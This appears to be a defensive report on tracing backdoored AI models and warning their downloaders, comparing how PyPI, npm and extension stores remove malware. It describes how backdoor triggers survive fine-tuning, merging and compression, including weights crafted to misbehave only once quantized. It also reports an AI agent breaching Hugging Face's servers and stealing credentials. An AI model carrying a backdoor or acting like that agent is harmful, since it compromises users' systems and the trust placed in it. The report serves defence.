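Comparing the weights themselves can find derived models that no tag reveals. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derived model stays close to its parent. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two lists of weights *a* and *b*, it is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where *a* · *b* means multiplying the matching weights and adding up the results, and |*a*| is the length of the list treated as an arrow in space. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, and close to 0 for large models with nothing in common.

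The difficulty is that all models from one public base look alike. The next table shows invented models with only three weights each.

| Model | Weights | Change from the public base |
|---|---|---|
| Public base | 0.50, −0.25, 0.75 | none |
| Backdoored model | 0.52, −0.25, 0.74 | 0.02, 0, −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned from the backdoored model | 0.52, −0.24, 0.74 | 0.02, 0.01, −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned from the public base | 0.49, −0.23, 0.75 | −0.01, 0.02, 0 |

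The last two models both have a similarity of more than 0.999 to the backdoored one, although only one of them derives from it. Comparing how each model differs from the public base works much better. The model fine-tuned from the backdoored one scores 0.91, and the other scores −0.40. An investigator therefore needs the public base as well as the malicious file, which is another reason for the hub to keep the files it takes down.

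This wouldn't always require downloading whole models. An investigator could fetch the same layer from each candidate, much as Düzgün fetched only parts of GGUF files, and download the rest only if that layer matched. Hugging Face could do the comparison more easily because it already stores the files.

The comparison would still miss some derived models. Heavy further training can hide the original change, and compression adds rounding errors that may be larger than the change. Merging mixes in changes from other models. A distilled model may share no weights with its teacher, in which case the comparison can't find it. A high score also shows only that two models are related, not that the trigger still works.

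### Whether the malicious part survives

The three types of attack differ in how easily they pass into a derived model. Bytes hidden after the weights, like those in the Mir2k files, should disappear when somebody converts the model, because the conversion software reads only the weights and settings that the header describes. A poisoned template is more likely to survive, although it is easy to check. Düzgün notes that safetensors and PyTorch models keep the same kind of template in a separate file, and people often copy that file unchanged when they fine-tune a model.

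Learned triggers are the hardest to predict. Ordinary fine-tuning often leaves them in place, as Luong and Chen found with LoRA, and distillation sometimes passes them on.

Merging can weaken a trigger by diluting it. If two models come from the same base *W*₀, and their fine-tuning made the changes Δ_A and Δ_B, an equal merge has the weights

*W* = *W*₀ + ½Δ_A + ½Δ_B.

Suppose a model normally scores the right answer 2 points above the attacker's, and a backdoor in Δ_A adds 6 points to the attacker's answer when the trigger appears, so the attacker's answer wins by 4. An equal merge of two models halves Δ_A. If that also halved its effect, the backdoor would add 3 points and the attacker's answer would still win by 1. In an equal merge of four models, only one of them backdoored, the backdoor would add 1.5 points and the attacker's answer would lose. Real models don't respond this neatly,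 so the point at which the trigger fails has to be found by testing. If the trigger is already in *W*₀, merging models that share this base does not dilute it.

Compression usually stores each weight with fewer digits, for example 0.5 instead of 0.52. Because it is designed to keep the model's behaviour as close as possible to the original, a strong trigger should survive in most cases, though a weak one might not. In principle, an attacker who knows the rounding rule could also choose weights that make the model behave normally at full size and badly once compressed. A clean result for the full-size model therefore doesn't show that its compressed versions are safe, and those are the ones most people run at home.

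Makers of derived models who know the trigger can use it to test the exact version they distribute. If they don't know the trigger, a few normal answers are weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, and it is safer to rebuild from a clean base if they still have their training data.

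## How package registries and extension stores handle the same problem

Package registries have dealt with malicious uploads for longer than model hubs have. Registries are public sites, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, where programmers get packages of ready-made code to use in their own programs. Both PyPI and npm let almost anyone publish, as Hugging Face does, and neither can delete a package from a computer that has already installed it. But they now block most reported malware within hours, and other programs can use public records of the removed packages to search for them. The makers of some code editors and browsers can remove malicious extensions from users' machines.

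### How PyPI blocks a package

PyPI used to take malware reports by email. Each project's page now has a "Report project as malware" button, which only logged-in users can see. According to PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved*, the form asks for a link to the file or lines of code that show the problem. The report goes to PyPI's administrators, whereas Hugging Face's report menu opens a public discussion that the attacker can read. PyPI also built a way for researchers' software to submit reports automatically.

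Until August 2024, PyPI's administrators mainly responded to malicious packages by deleting the whole project. Deletion is close to irreversible, so a mistake could do lasting damage to an honest developer. PyPI had one full-time security employee at the time, and the other administrators were volunteers, so a malicious package could stay available all night or all weekend before anyone was ready to make the decision.

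Quarantine lets a registry block a project before deciding whether to delete it. According to PyPI's *Project Quarantine*, an administrator marks the project, from a phone if necessary, and installers such as pip then find no files under its name. The owner can't change the project during the quarantine, which prevents an attacker from replacing the evidence. An administrator later restores or deletes the project.

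In the first few months, PyPI quarantined about 140 projects and restored only one. That project's code was deliberately hard to read, which broke PyPI's rules, and its owner fixed it when asked. PyPI's quarantines were much more accurate than the scanners on Hugging Face, which mostly flag harmless models, probably because PyPI's reports come from people who have looked at the code.

PyPI then worked on letting reports trigger a quarantine without an administrator. An attacker could abuse such a system by filing false reports to take an honest project offline, so one early proposal required reports from two trusted researchers, or from one trusted researcher and one ordinary user. Fake accounts alone could not block a package under that rule, because at least one report had to come from a trusted researcher. PyPI has since started quarantining packages automatically, though the exact rule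 may differ from this proposal.

The main weakness of the original design is that it blocks every version of a project. Suppose an attacker steals a developer's password and adds a malicious version 5 to a package with four years of clean releases. A quarantine stops people from installing version 5, but also version 4. PyPI accepted this because most malware reports concern new projects with a single release, and it put off building a quarantine for individual versions.

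### Telling installers why a package is missing

In 2025 PyPI began to publish each project's status in a form that programs can read. A project can be active, archived (its owner expects no more updates) or quarantined. The standard that defines these statuses also includes "deprecated" for obsolete projects, but PyPI did not support it at first. An installer that requests a quarantined project gets no files, but it does get the project's status and can warn the user.

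Unlike a model hub's "not found" error for a deleted model, a registry's removal marker gives an engineer whose installation fails a reason to suspect malware. Mirrors can also read the marker and stop offering their copies.

The standard allows a reason as well as a status, but PyPI did not publish reasons when it introduced the markers, so an engineer would learn that the package is unsafe but not whether it stole passwords. Engineers also see the warning only if their installer displays it. Once an administrator deletes the project, pip gets an ordinary "not found" error, so the explanation may last only as long as the quarantine.

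### The LiteLLM and telnyx attacks

Two attacks in early 2026 tested this system on packages that many people already trusted. LiteLLM lets a program use many language models through one interface, and telnyx connects programs to a telephone and messaging service. According to PyPI's *Incident Report*, attackers got access tokens through a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner, and published new versions of both packages that stole passwords and keys. The table gives PyPI's times.

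| Package | Upload to first report | First report to quarantine | Upload to quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
| telnyx | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |

Thirteen users reported LiteLLM with the malware button. In the 152 minutes before the quarantine, the malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads, which is

119,000 / 152 ≈ 780 downloads a minute.

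LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million downloads a week, or roughly 1,700 a minute. The malicious versions were downloaded at about 46% of that rate. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations use whatever version is newest. The rest are set to an older version that the project has already used, a practice called pinning, and the attack did not reach them.

The estimate assumes that traffic during the two and a half hours of the attack was close to the weekly average, which may not be true. The number of affected computers is also uncertain. Many downloads come from automated systems that build a fresh copy of a program several times a day, so one company could account for hundreds of downloads.

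At 780 downloads a minute, about 56,000 came in the 72 minutes between the first report and the quarantine. A faster response could have prevented almost half the total, but even an instant one would have left the more than 60,000 downloads that came before the first report.

PyPI quarantined telnyx automatically once trusted researchers had sent enough reports. The time from first report to quarantine was still 45 minutes longer than for LiteLLM. PyPI doesn't explain the difference, but a quarantine that requires several reports can't start until the last of them arrives. Automation probably helps most at night, when a manual quarantine might be delayed until an administrator wakes up.

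These times are fairly typical of PyPI. PyPI (2025) says it processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. About 160 took more than a day, and the slowest took four days. In 2023 most responses took less than about eight hours, according to PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023), but that analysis left out seven cases that took more than two weeks. All these times are measured from when somebody reports a package, so they don't show how long malware was available before anyone noticed it.

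*A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) measures how long malicious releases stayed online in a set of known attacks on package registries. The median was 3.1 hours, and the longest was 2.5 days among those with a known removal time. Less conspicuous malware can last much longer. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes attackers who had published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023. Together, these packages had only a third as many downloads as the malicious LiteLLM versions had in a few hours, which may be why they attracted so little attention.

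To reduce the damage, PyPI advises users to wait before installing new releases. A user can set an installer to ignore any version published in the last three days, so that other people have time to find malware in it. This would have avoided both attacks and every release in *A Difference Without a Distinction* with a known removal time. However, it also delays urgent security fixes by three days unless the user makes an exception for them, and it doesn't protect against malware that goes unnoticed for months.

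PyPI worked with the developers of both packages to replace the stolen tokens and remove the malicious versions, and published an advisory for each package. It could not write to the people behind the 119,000 downloads. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (Duan, Alrawi and colleagues, 2020) points out that registries let people install packages without an account, so a registry usually has no name or address for them.

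### What npm leaves under the name

When npm removes a package that was malicious from the start, it publishes a harmless placeholder under the same name, with the version number 0.0.1-security. On the page for one such package, npm-cli-docs, npm explains that the package contained malicious code and gives a link for finding the advisory.

Unlike an empty page, the placeholder lets somebody who looks up the package months later find out why it disappeared, and it prevents attackers from registering the name again. PyPI also routinely blocks the names of projects it removes as malicious, according to CERT.at's *Lock the Ghost* (2026). It doesn't block the name of a project that its owner deleted, so an attacker can still take over some abandoned names, much as on Hugging Face.

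Keeping a removed package's name from attackers matters because programs and people still request it. Language models sometimes recommend packages when they write code, and *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found 13 recommended npm names that belonged to placeholders for removed malware. A programmer who followed one of those recommendations would install an empty package. Another 15 recommended names belonged to unpublished npm packages, two of which had malware records. Such names are attractive to attackers if no placeholder occupies them.

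A placeholder works less well when the attacker has hijacked a real package, because people still need the clean versions. npm then has to remove the bad versions one by one. The ChainDrop attack of 4 August 2026 showed how difficult that can be when the malware spreads by itself.

The attacker took over the GitHub account of the developer of keyv, a very popular npm package for storing data, and published a malicious version at 09:35 UTC. It stole access keys from computers that installed it and used them to publish infected versions of other people's packages. By 13:20 the attack had reached 444 packages and 2,212 versions, as Likhith reports in *ChainDrop npm Worm* (2026). That is about ten new malicious versions a minute on average. Other counts differ, partly because investigators counted at different times, but Microsoft, which owns npm, also puts the number of packages above 400.

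Somebody posted a public warning on GitHub at 10:17, and npm began removing versions at 10:39. The malicious version of keyv was gone by about 11:15, an hour and 40 minutes after it appeared. By 18:10, npm users were getting safe versions of all 11 packages from the first wave. But npm was still offering infected versions of two packages by default, from Deliveroo and the photo-editing company Picsart, more than seven hours after the attack reached those companies.

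Removing a version infected with ChainDrop from npm stopped new infections from that version, but the malware could still use stolen keys to infect other packages. To stop it, the owners of those keys also had to revoke them. When a malicious model has no way to spread, the hub can at least finish the takedown.

Victims therefore needed to hear about the attack quickly, and npm's placeholder could not reach them. News sites and security companies published lists of affected packages within a day or so. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), a government advisory from 6 August, named the 11 original packages, gave the hashes of the malicious files and told organisations to rebuild any system that had installed them. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes similar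 advice from a security researcher, who warned that a company may have installed an infected package even if it does not use it. Packages often install other packages that the programmer never chose, so few people could tell from a list of names whether the attack affected them, and the rest needed a program to check.

### Advisories that programs can read

A malware advisory is a public record that a named package is malicious. Most registries and security companies publish advisories in a shared format, OSV, so that programs that check for malware don't have to handle dozens of formats. OSV was originally created to describe accidental security flaws in open-source software.

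Suppose somebody finds malware in version 1.4.2 of an invented Python package called colour-chart. An OSV record would have its own identifier and give the registry (PyPI), the package's name and the affected version. It could also describe what the malware does and credit the people who reported it. A program can search for the package using only the registry, name and version. The record remains useful after PyPI deletes the project, because it doesn't depend on the project's page.

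The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, keeps a public collection of such records, called malicious-packages. It started in 2023 with more than 15,000 reports, and researchers, companies and automated scanners add to it daily. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* describes how GitHub copies these records into its own Advisory Database, which covers eight package systems, including npm, PyPI and Go.

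The two databases use different names for the same registry, and some records lack a usable version number, which complicates copying. GitHub also contributes its own npm findings to the OpenSSF collection, so a simple import would copy them back. To prevent this, GitHub's software checks where each record came from and skips the ones GitHub contributed. More than half of the new npm records each month were GitHub's own.

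GitHub publishes the imported records without human review because it decided that a delay of days would be too dangerous when a package is stealing passwords. The risk is that somebody could add a false record about a package with millions of users and send them all a false alarm.

GitHub has three safeguards against this. The import stops completely and alerts staff if it would create more records than a set limit, since a sudden jump may mean something is wrong with the source. Each record links to the exact change in the OpenSSF collection that it came from, so staff can trace an error. GitHub can also undo a whole import at once. The first safeguard would not catch a single false record about a popular package, which could do more harm than hundreds about obscure ones. GitHub depends on somebody noticing such a mistake, after which OpenSSF can withdraw the record.

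eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that advisories did not cover all of the long-running npm campaign that Arghire describes, so a project could have passed an advisory check and still contained the malware.

### How an alert reaches a project

GitHub's Dependabot is a tool that checks which packages a project uses. Most software projects keep a list of their packages in a file, and a large share of projects store that file on GitHub. This allows GitHub to warn people about a package without knowing who downloaded it. With the invented colour-chart package, the steps would be:

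1. A team's web shop lists colour-chart 1.4.2 among its packages.
2. PyPI removes colour-chart, and a researcher adds a record to the OpenSSF collection.
3. GitHub imports the record and publishes it as an advisory.
4. Dependabot compares the advisory with the web shop's list and finds a match.
5. The team gets an alert with the name of the file, the affected version and advice on what to do.

GitHub's *Dependabot malware alerts* explains that the email goes to people who can change the project and have notifications turned on. GitHub does not tell the public which projects have a malicious package. PyPI never learns that the web shop exists, and GitHub knows only that the project lists the package, not whether anyone on the team installed it.

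GitHub first announced these alerts in June 2022 but soon paused them because many organisations were getting false alarms. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts paused for malware advisories* traces most of the complaints to private packages. For example, a company might have an unpublished internal package called billing-tools. An attacker who learned the name could publish a malicious billing-tools on npm with a higher version number, hoping that the company's computers would install it by mistake. After npm removed the fake, Dependabot would find the name in the company's list of dependencies and raise an alert, even though the company had been using its own safe package all along.

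The alerts stayed off for nearly four years. GitHub brought them back for npm in March 2026, according to its *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies*. By default, Dependabot now sends an alert only when an advisory names specific malicious versions. The company with billing-tools 2.3 would not get an alert about version 99, though a package with the same name and version as a malicious one could still trigger a false alert. Malware alerts also appear separately from alerts about ordinary security flaws, so teams can deal with them first.

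In July 2026 GitHub used the OpenSSF records to extend its malicious-package alerts to all eight package systems in its database, according to GitHub's *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems*. Teams still have to turn the alerts on, and when they do, Dependabot also checks the project against older advisories. Making the alerts optional reduces complaints, but the teams that pay least attention to security are probably the least likely to turn them on. GitHub could turn them on for everyone when an advisory names an exact version of a public package, since false alarms should be rare in that case.

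Even a team that turns the alerts on can miss an infection. Dependabot checks only the main version of a project stored on GitHub, and it skips archived projects. A programmer who installed a package by hand to try it out and never added it to the project's dependency list gets no alert. The LiteLLM attack reached people who had asked for the newest version without naming one, and their lists may say only "litellm". By the time the advisory appeared, the newest version was clean again, so such a list could not show whether the project had installed the malicious one. The team would have to check its installation logs.

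Programmers can also check a project's packages against the same advisories by running the `npm audit` command. This works for projects that are not on GitHub, but somebody has to think of running it.

In 2020, before malware advisories existed, Duan and colleagues reported 339 malicious packages to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, and the registries confirmed 278. Three had more than 100,000 downloads each. The researchers obtained CVE numbers, which normally identify accidental security flaws, for those three because many companies already searched their systems for software with a CVE number. Malware advisories also let companies search for affected software, but researchers no longer have to present an attack as a flaw.

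### Removing an extension from users' machines

Extension stores, unlike package registries, have a way to reach users after installation. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, and Google's Chrome browser let users add features by installing extensions from an online store. The editor or browser keeps contacting the store after installation, mainly to fetch updates, and can also check whether the store has declared an extension malicious.

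According to Microsoft's documentation for Visual Studio Code, when Microsoft confirms that an extension is malicious, it removes the extension from the marketplace and adds it to a block list. Each copy of the editor checks that list and uninstalls any listed extension it finds. The user doesn't have to read an advisory or know that anything is wrong.

The best-known case was a mistake. In February 2025 researchers reported suspicious code in Material Theme, an extension that changes the editor's colours. Together with a related set of icons, it had nearly 9 million installations. Microsoft agreed with the researchers, banned the publisher and removed the extensions from users' editors. In March it apologised for wrongly flagging the publisher and restored the account. The suspicious code was old and hard to read, but not malicious. Losing a colour theme for a few weeks does little harm,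 but wrongly removing an extension that people needed for their work could have stopped projects at thousands of companies within hours.

Chrome usually disables a malicious extension instead of deleting it. In February 2021 Google did this to The Great Suspender, which had about two million users and saved memory by pausing inactive tabs. Its original developer had sold it in 2020, and the new owner had added code that could run instructions from an outside server. Users saw a notice that the extension contained malware. Many also lost track of their paused tabs, because the page addresses were stored in links that only worked with the extension. Since 2023 Chrome has also notified users when an extension they have installed leaves the store for other reasons, such as breaking the rules, but it lets them decide whether to remove it.

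Remotely removing an extension can't undo what it has already done. In December 2024 an attacker published a malicious version of a Chrome extension with about 400,000 users, made by the security company Cyberhaven. It was active for roughly a day and could steal the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. Chrome's automatic updates delivered the malicious version and its clean replacement equally quickly, but anyone whose cookies the attacker had copied still needed to log out of those sites or change their passwords.

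The power also covers only Microsoft's own software. Several popular editors use the same underlying code as Visual Studio Code but get their extensions from a different store, Open VSX. If Microsoft blocks an extension, people who installed it in one of those editors may keep it until Open VSX acts too.

### Removed packages that remain available

Package registries, like model hubs, have mirrors. Universities and companies run them so that people nearby can download packages faster, and a mirror may keep a malicious package after the registry has removed it. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) explains that mirrors are not fully synchronized with the registry, and describes a search of 23 mirrors of npm, PyPI and RubyGems to collect malware that the registries no longer offered.

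*IntelliRadar* (2024) reports a scan of popular PyPI mirrors, including those run by Tsinghua University and Tencent, that found more than 1,000 malicious packages. PyPI had not formally notified the mirrors of its removals, so the researchers contacted the operators themselves. PyPI has since introduced its status markers, and a mirror that reads them can respond to a quarantine automatically. A mirror that only copies new files would still keep files it had already copied.

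People keep downloading malicious packages after they are discovered. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) measured the time between a malicious package's discovery and its last recorded download, and found that this gap was long for 72.34% of packages. Some of the late downloads probably came from researchers or from mirrors copying the packages, so the figure does not show that most of these packages were still infecting people.

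The problem is larger in Go, a programming language developed at Google. Go packages usually live on GitHub, but programmers normally get them through a proxy, a server run by Google that keeps its own copy of each version. The copy ensures that programs can still be built even if a developer deletes a package they need. It also means that deleting a malicious package from GitHub doesn't remove it from the proxy.

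Bae and Yagemann (2026), in *Beyond Takedown*, studied a campaign that copied legitimate Go packages and added malware, and found that the Go module proxy kept supplying malicious versions after they had disappeared from GitHub. They identified 2,289 malicious versions on the proxy. In June 2025 they checked 390 of these on GitHub and found that 74 were gone. The proxy still supplied all 74 in July. By August, 1,586 of the 2,289 had disappeared from GitHub, and the proxy had supplied at least 1,577 of those in July. This second result is weaker evidence, because some of those versions may still have been on GitHub in July.

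After the researchers reported their findings, Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 versions on the proxy, and GitHub removed 684 repositories that were still online. So the proxy's operator can act, but a takedown on GitHub was not enough to prompt it. Bae and Yagemann suggest that Go publish a machine-readable list of the versions removed from the proxy, with the date of each removal. Investigators could then see which parts of a campaign were still available.

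PyPI has a similar gap on its own servers. When somebody deletes a project, PyPI removes it from the index that installers search but leaves the files on a separate server, where anyone with the direct address can still download them. In *Admin on Apache Org Exposed for 2.5 Years via Deleted PyPI Package*, Marshall (2026) used PyPI's public records to work out the addresses and recovered 678,376 files from 150,868 deleted packages. Most of these packages were presumably harmless and no longer wanted by their owners. PyPI told Marshall that it erases files completely only when somebody reports that they contain personal data, and that mirrors keep copies anyway.

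Few people would type such an address by hand, but uv, a popular installer, automatically saves each file's direct address when it records the packages a project uses. CERT.at published a harmless test package, deleted it, and asked uv to install a project that used it on a clean setup. uv fetched the deleted package without warning. Three other installers that CERT.at tried did not fetch it, because they check PyPI's index first.

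CERT.at also looked at umap, a package its owner had removed. Programmers downloaded the last genuine version more than 1,000 times in early 2026, about two months after its removal, mostly through uv. Being able to download the removed file kept their projects working, but if it had been malware, it would have kept infecting every new computer that installed those projects. CERT.at found only a few downloads of other removed packages, so the problem may be fairly small in practice. PyPI could prevent such infections by moving malicious files to a separate archive for researchers, as CERT.at recommends, while leaving harmless deleted files where they are.

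The table compares how these systems treat a package or extension once somebody has confirmed that it is malicious.

| System | What it removes | What it records | What users learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | Blocks the project, then deletes it or its bad versions; the files can stay on its file server | A quarantine marker during the block; an advisory | Installers can show a warning; earlier users get no message |
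| npm | The malicious versions or the whole package | A placeholder for a package that was malicious from the start; an advisory | An explanation on the package's page; a match in `npm audit` |
| Go proxy | Versions that somebody reports to the Go team | No public list of removed versions | No message to earlier users |
| GitHub's Dependabot | Nothing | An advisory with the package's name and usually its versions | An alert, if the project is on GitHub, lists the package and has alerts turned on |
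| Visual Studio Code | The extension, from the store and from users' editors | A block list | The extension disappears from the editor |
| Chrome | The extension from the store; disables it in users' browsers | A block list | A notice in the browser |

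## Finding and warning those who already downloaded

To warn people who already have a malicious model, a hub needs a way to contact them or to deliver a warning through software they already use. Hugging Face can probably identify many people who were logged in when they downloaded the model. The public download count gives little idea of how many others downloaded it.

### What a download count measures

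Hugging Face's download counts measure requests for files rather than the number of people who downloaded a model. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, as of October 2024 the hub counted only requests for certain "query files", by default the configuration file, so that downloading a model whose weights fill 20 files would not count as 20 downloads. In GGUF repositories, however, every GGUF file counts, so one person who copies a repository containing eight compressed versions of a model adds eight downloads.

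The hub's download count includes HEAD requests, which ask for a file's details without its contents. The client sends one when it checks whether its cached copy is current. A server that reloads a cached model every night could therefore add 30 downloads a month.

The download count can also be too low. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* explains how a company can make the client fetch models through the company's own server. If that server keeps a copy, 50 employees could use a model that the hub recorded as one download. Models that people share within a company or copy to another site can therefore have more affected users than downloads, although Düzgün writes that the number of affected users must be equal to or lower than the number of downloads.

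Software can deliberately raise a model's download count. Software Mansion's *triggerHuggingFaceDownloadCounter()* documents a function that does this for the company's own models, presumably so that the hub counts downloads made through its library. An attacker could send similar requests to make a model look popular, which may be how Open-OSS/privacy-filter reached 244,000 recorded downloads.

Some of the requests counted as downloads have come from the hub itself. In an old forum thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, the user jodiak described a private model that had about 11 downloads although jodiak had only viewed its page. A reply confirmed that Hugging Face's hosted service for trying out models was adding to the count. Another user, who records download totals daily, reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* that the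 all-time figure was sometimes lower than the day before. Investigators should therefore note the date of any count they publish.

Hugging Face counts dataset downloads more carefully than model downloads. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, all files requested from one IP address within five minutes count as a single download. The same rule would remove some double counting for models, but a server that checked for updates every night would still add a download each time.

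### What the hub can know about downloaders

The hub records more about downloads than the public count shows. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a paid service that gives organisations a log of every request for their models. Each entry includes the time, repository, country and region, and the downloading program's self-reported name. It also has a scrambled user ID if the person was logged in, or a scrambled IP address if not. Publishers can use these to count different downloaders but not to contact them.

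Hugging Face produces the scrambled IDs, so it must have the real ones at some point, and it has an email address for each account. If it still has the records, it could probably list the logged-in users who downloaded a malicious model. The program names would help it exclude scanners, and they often include a version number, which could show who loaded a crafted configuration file with a vulnerable version of Transformers.

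It is unclear how long Hugging Face keeps its request logs. Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* gives a 90-day period for bandwidth measurements, but organisations can see only how much each member downloaded and when they last did so, not which models they downloaded. If the hub keeps request logs for about as long, it would have no record of many early downloaders of a malicious model discovered after a year online. It should save a repository's logs as soon as it disables the repository.

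Privacy rules seem to allow this. ConductAtlas' *hugging face privacy policy* shows a policy dated March 2023, with no recorded changes up to October 2026. The policy lets Hugging Face access users' content without consent for purposes such as security, and ConductAtlas reads it as also letting the company disclose user information for security reasons. Emailing people about malware they downloaded fits those purposes well. ConductAtlas notes that the company also collects IP addresses from people without accounts, and these addresses count as personal data under European law. Saving the logs of one malicious repository is much easier to justify than keeping everyone's download history indefinitely.

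The hub may be able to reach a downloader even if it has only an IP address and no email address. It could send the IP addresses and download times to national cyber response teams, which could ask internet providers and companies to pass on a warning. This would work best for companies with fixed addresses. Home users' addresses often change, so their providers would also need to have kept records of who was using each address at the time.

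A developer who gates a model has a way to contact its users, because people must log in and share their username and email address before they can download it. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, the developer can download a list of everyone who asked for access. The developer can also reset a person's access, which sends that person an email with an optional reason. If somebody hijacks an honest developer's account and adds malware to a gated model, the developer could use this feature to warn users once the hub has secured the account.

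If the developer is the attacker, the list gives the attacker the victims' names and email addresses. The warning would then have to come from the hub, and it should tell people to distrust any messages from the model's developer. The list also includes people who asked for access but never downloaded the model, and omits colleagues who got the files from someone on the list.

### Email from the hub

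No published account of the incidents described above mentions Hugging Face or any other hub contacting the people who downloaded a malicious model. A hub may have done so privately, but as far as the public record shows, downloaders have had to find out from security companies, the press or their own software.

Hugging Face has contacted users about breaches of its own systems. TechTarget reported that in 2024, after somebody gained access to secrets stored in Spaces, the company revoked some of the exposed tokens and emailed their owners.

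Hugging Face used a public notice for its next major breach, in July 2026. An AI agent uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on the company's servers, then stole internal credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised all users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. The company said it was still assessing whether the attacker had reached customers' data and would contact affected parties directly "as required". Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* also reported that the investigation was continuing.

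The notice was clear and came within days, but it could only help people who saw it. One reader asked in the comments whether there was a feed for future security notices, and the published comments contain no answer. A feed would be cheap to run and could also announce malicious models. Few ordinary users would subscribe, but companies could connect it to their existing security alert systems.

An email about a malicious model should name the repository, list the dates on which the recipient downloaded it, and explain what the malware does and what to do first. Because criminals send similar emails, Hugging Face should show the same warning when the user logs in to its website, and recommend going there directly instead of following a link. Someone with an infected computer should log in from another device.

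Email is especially useful for warning people about learned triggers. Anyone who has published a derived model on Hugging Face has an account there, so the hub can email the publishers of derived models it finds through model tags or by comparing weights.

### Warnings that don't need a contact list

A notice on the model's old page reaches people who return to look for the model, but those whose copy still works have little reason to return. Such notices have been used for datasets. When researchers withdrew Tiny Images, a large image dataset, its page on Papers with Code showed a prominent warning not to use it. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends placing such notices where people used to get the data.

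The finder's advisory can give more detail. Düzgün published file hashes, search patterns and a free tool called gguf-radar, which looks for suspicious templates and hidden bytes in GGUF files without running them. The tool can also write a clean copy with the same weights. Local Model Watch and Cornelißen summarised the findings in Japanese and German, so the warning reached people who would not have read the original. Still, an advisory mainly reaches people who follow security news, and someone who downloaded a model to chat with at home probably doesn't.

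File hashes let a company search thousands of computers at once for exact copies, but somebody has to run the search.

Antivirus programs search automatically, so they can protect people who have never heard of the model, but large model files are difficult to scan. One of the Mir2k files had about half a megabyte of filler after the hidden program, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. The other contained a compressed version of the program, which lacked the patterns that antivirus products normally recognise. Antivirus programs would need to read the GGUF header, find where the weights end and examine everything after that point.

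A dependency scanner, such as GitHub's Dependabot, can alert a team if it has a record of which models the team uses. At least one company, the software security firm Socket, sells this for models. *Announcing Experimental Malware Scanning for the Hugging Face Ecosystem* (Jiang, October 2025) describes its service, which checks named Hugging Face models for malware. The malware pages are available on Socket's free plan, but automated checks require an enterprise subscription. The service won't help a student who tried a model once and never listed it anywhere.

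The client program could warn many people these other methods miss, including those without accounts. Hugging Face could send a specific response for malware, so that the client stops and explains the danger instead of quietly loading the cached copy. This would be a small change, because the client already contacts the hub.

The warning would not reach everyone. A script that requests an exact version already in the cache doesn't contact the hub, so people who follow the good advice to specify a version would not see it. People who work offline, use an old version of the client or run the model in another program would also miss it.

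### How many people act on a warning

Nobody appears to have measured how people respond to a warning about a malicious model. The closest evidence comes from trials with website owners, but these trials are several years old and concern less urgent problems.

In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020), Maass, Stöver and colleagues contacted owners of German websites that used Google Analytics without a legally required privacy setting. The trial included 4,594 owners, and the researchers looked up their contact details by hand because more than half of the emails had bounced in some earlier studies. Of the owners they contacted, 56.6% fixed the problem, compared with 9.2% of those they didn't contact.

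The sender and wording mattered a lot. Emails from computer scientists about visitors' privacy led 33.9% of site owners to act, compared with 76.3% for letters from a university law group that described a breach of the law. In a survey after the trial, 19.5% of owners said they hadn't known that their site used Google Analytics. People who use a product with a malicious model inside it may also not know the model is there.

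In *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021), Maass, Clement and Hollick studied a more dangerous problem, websites that exposed private files such as copies of their databases. They sent letters or emails to German operators in 2018. Letters raised the share who fixed the problem by up to 25 percentage points. Describing possible attacks did not reliably help, and sometimes made operators less likely to act.

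A letter is too slow when somebody has stolen a password, and Hugging Face may not have most users' postal addresses. But the results suggest that people respond better to a message that looks official. They are also a reason to test different wordings before an emergency, since a frightening description of the malware might discourage some people from responding.

Such tests raise an ethical problem. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) left its control group unwarned until the end of the study and argued that the added risk was minor and temporary. Delaying a warning would be unacceptable for people whose passwords were being stolen. A hub could instead warn everyone immediately and vary only the wording.

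National response teams have also had good results. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes three email campaigns warning about internet domains that outsiders could tamper with. Most of the emails went out in 2017 and 2018, and one campaign went to 168 national teams. The campaigns led to fixes for 97.96% of the vulnerable domains and 53.59% of the vulnerable nameservers, the machines that direct traffic for those domains. Some owners might have fixed the problem anyway, and about 2% of the teams said the problem was outside their remit. Still, the results make these teams a promising way to reach companies that downloaded a model anonymously.

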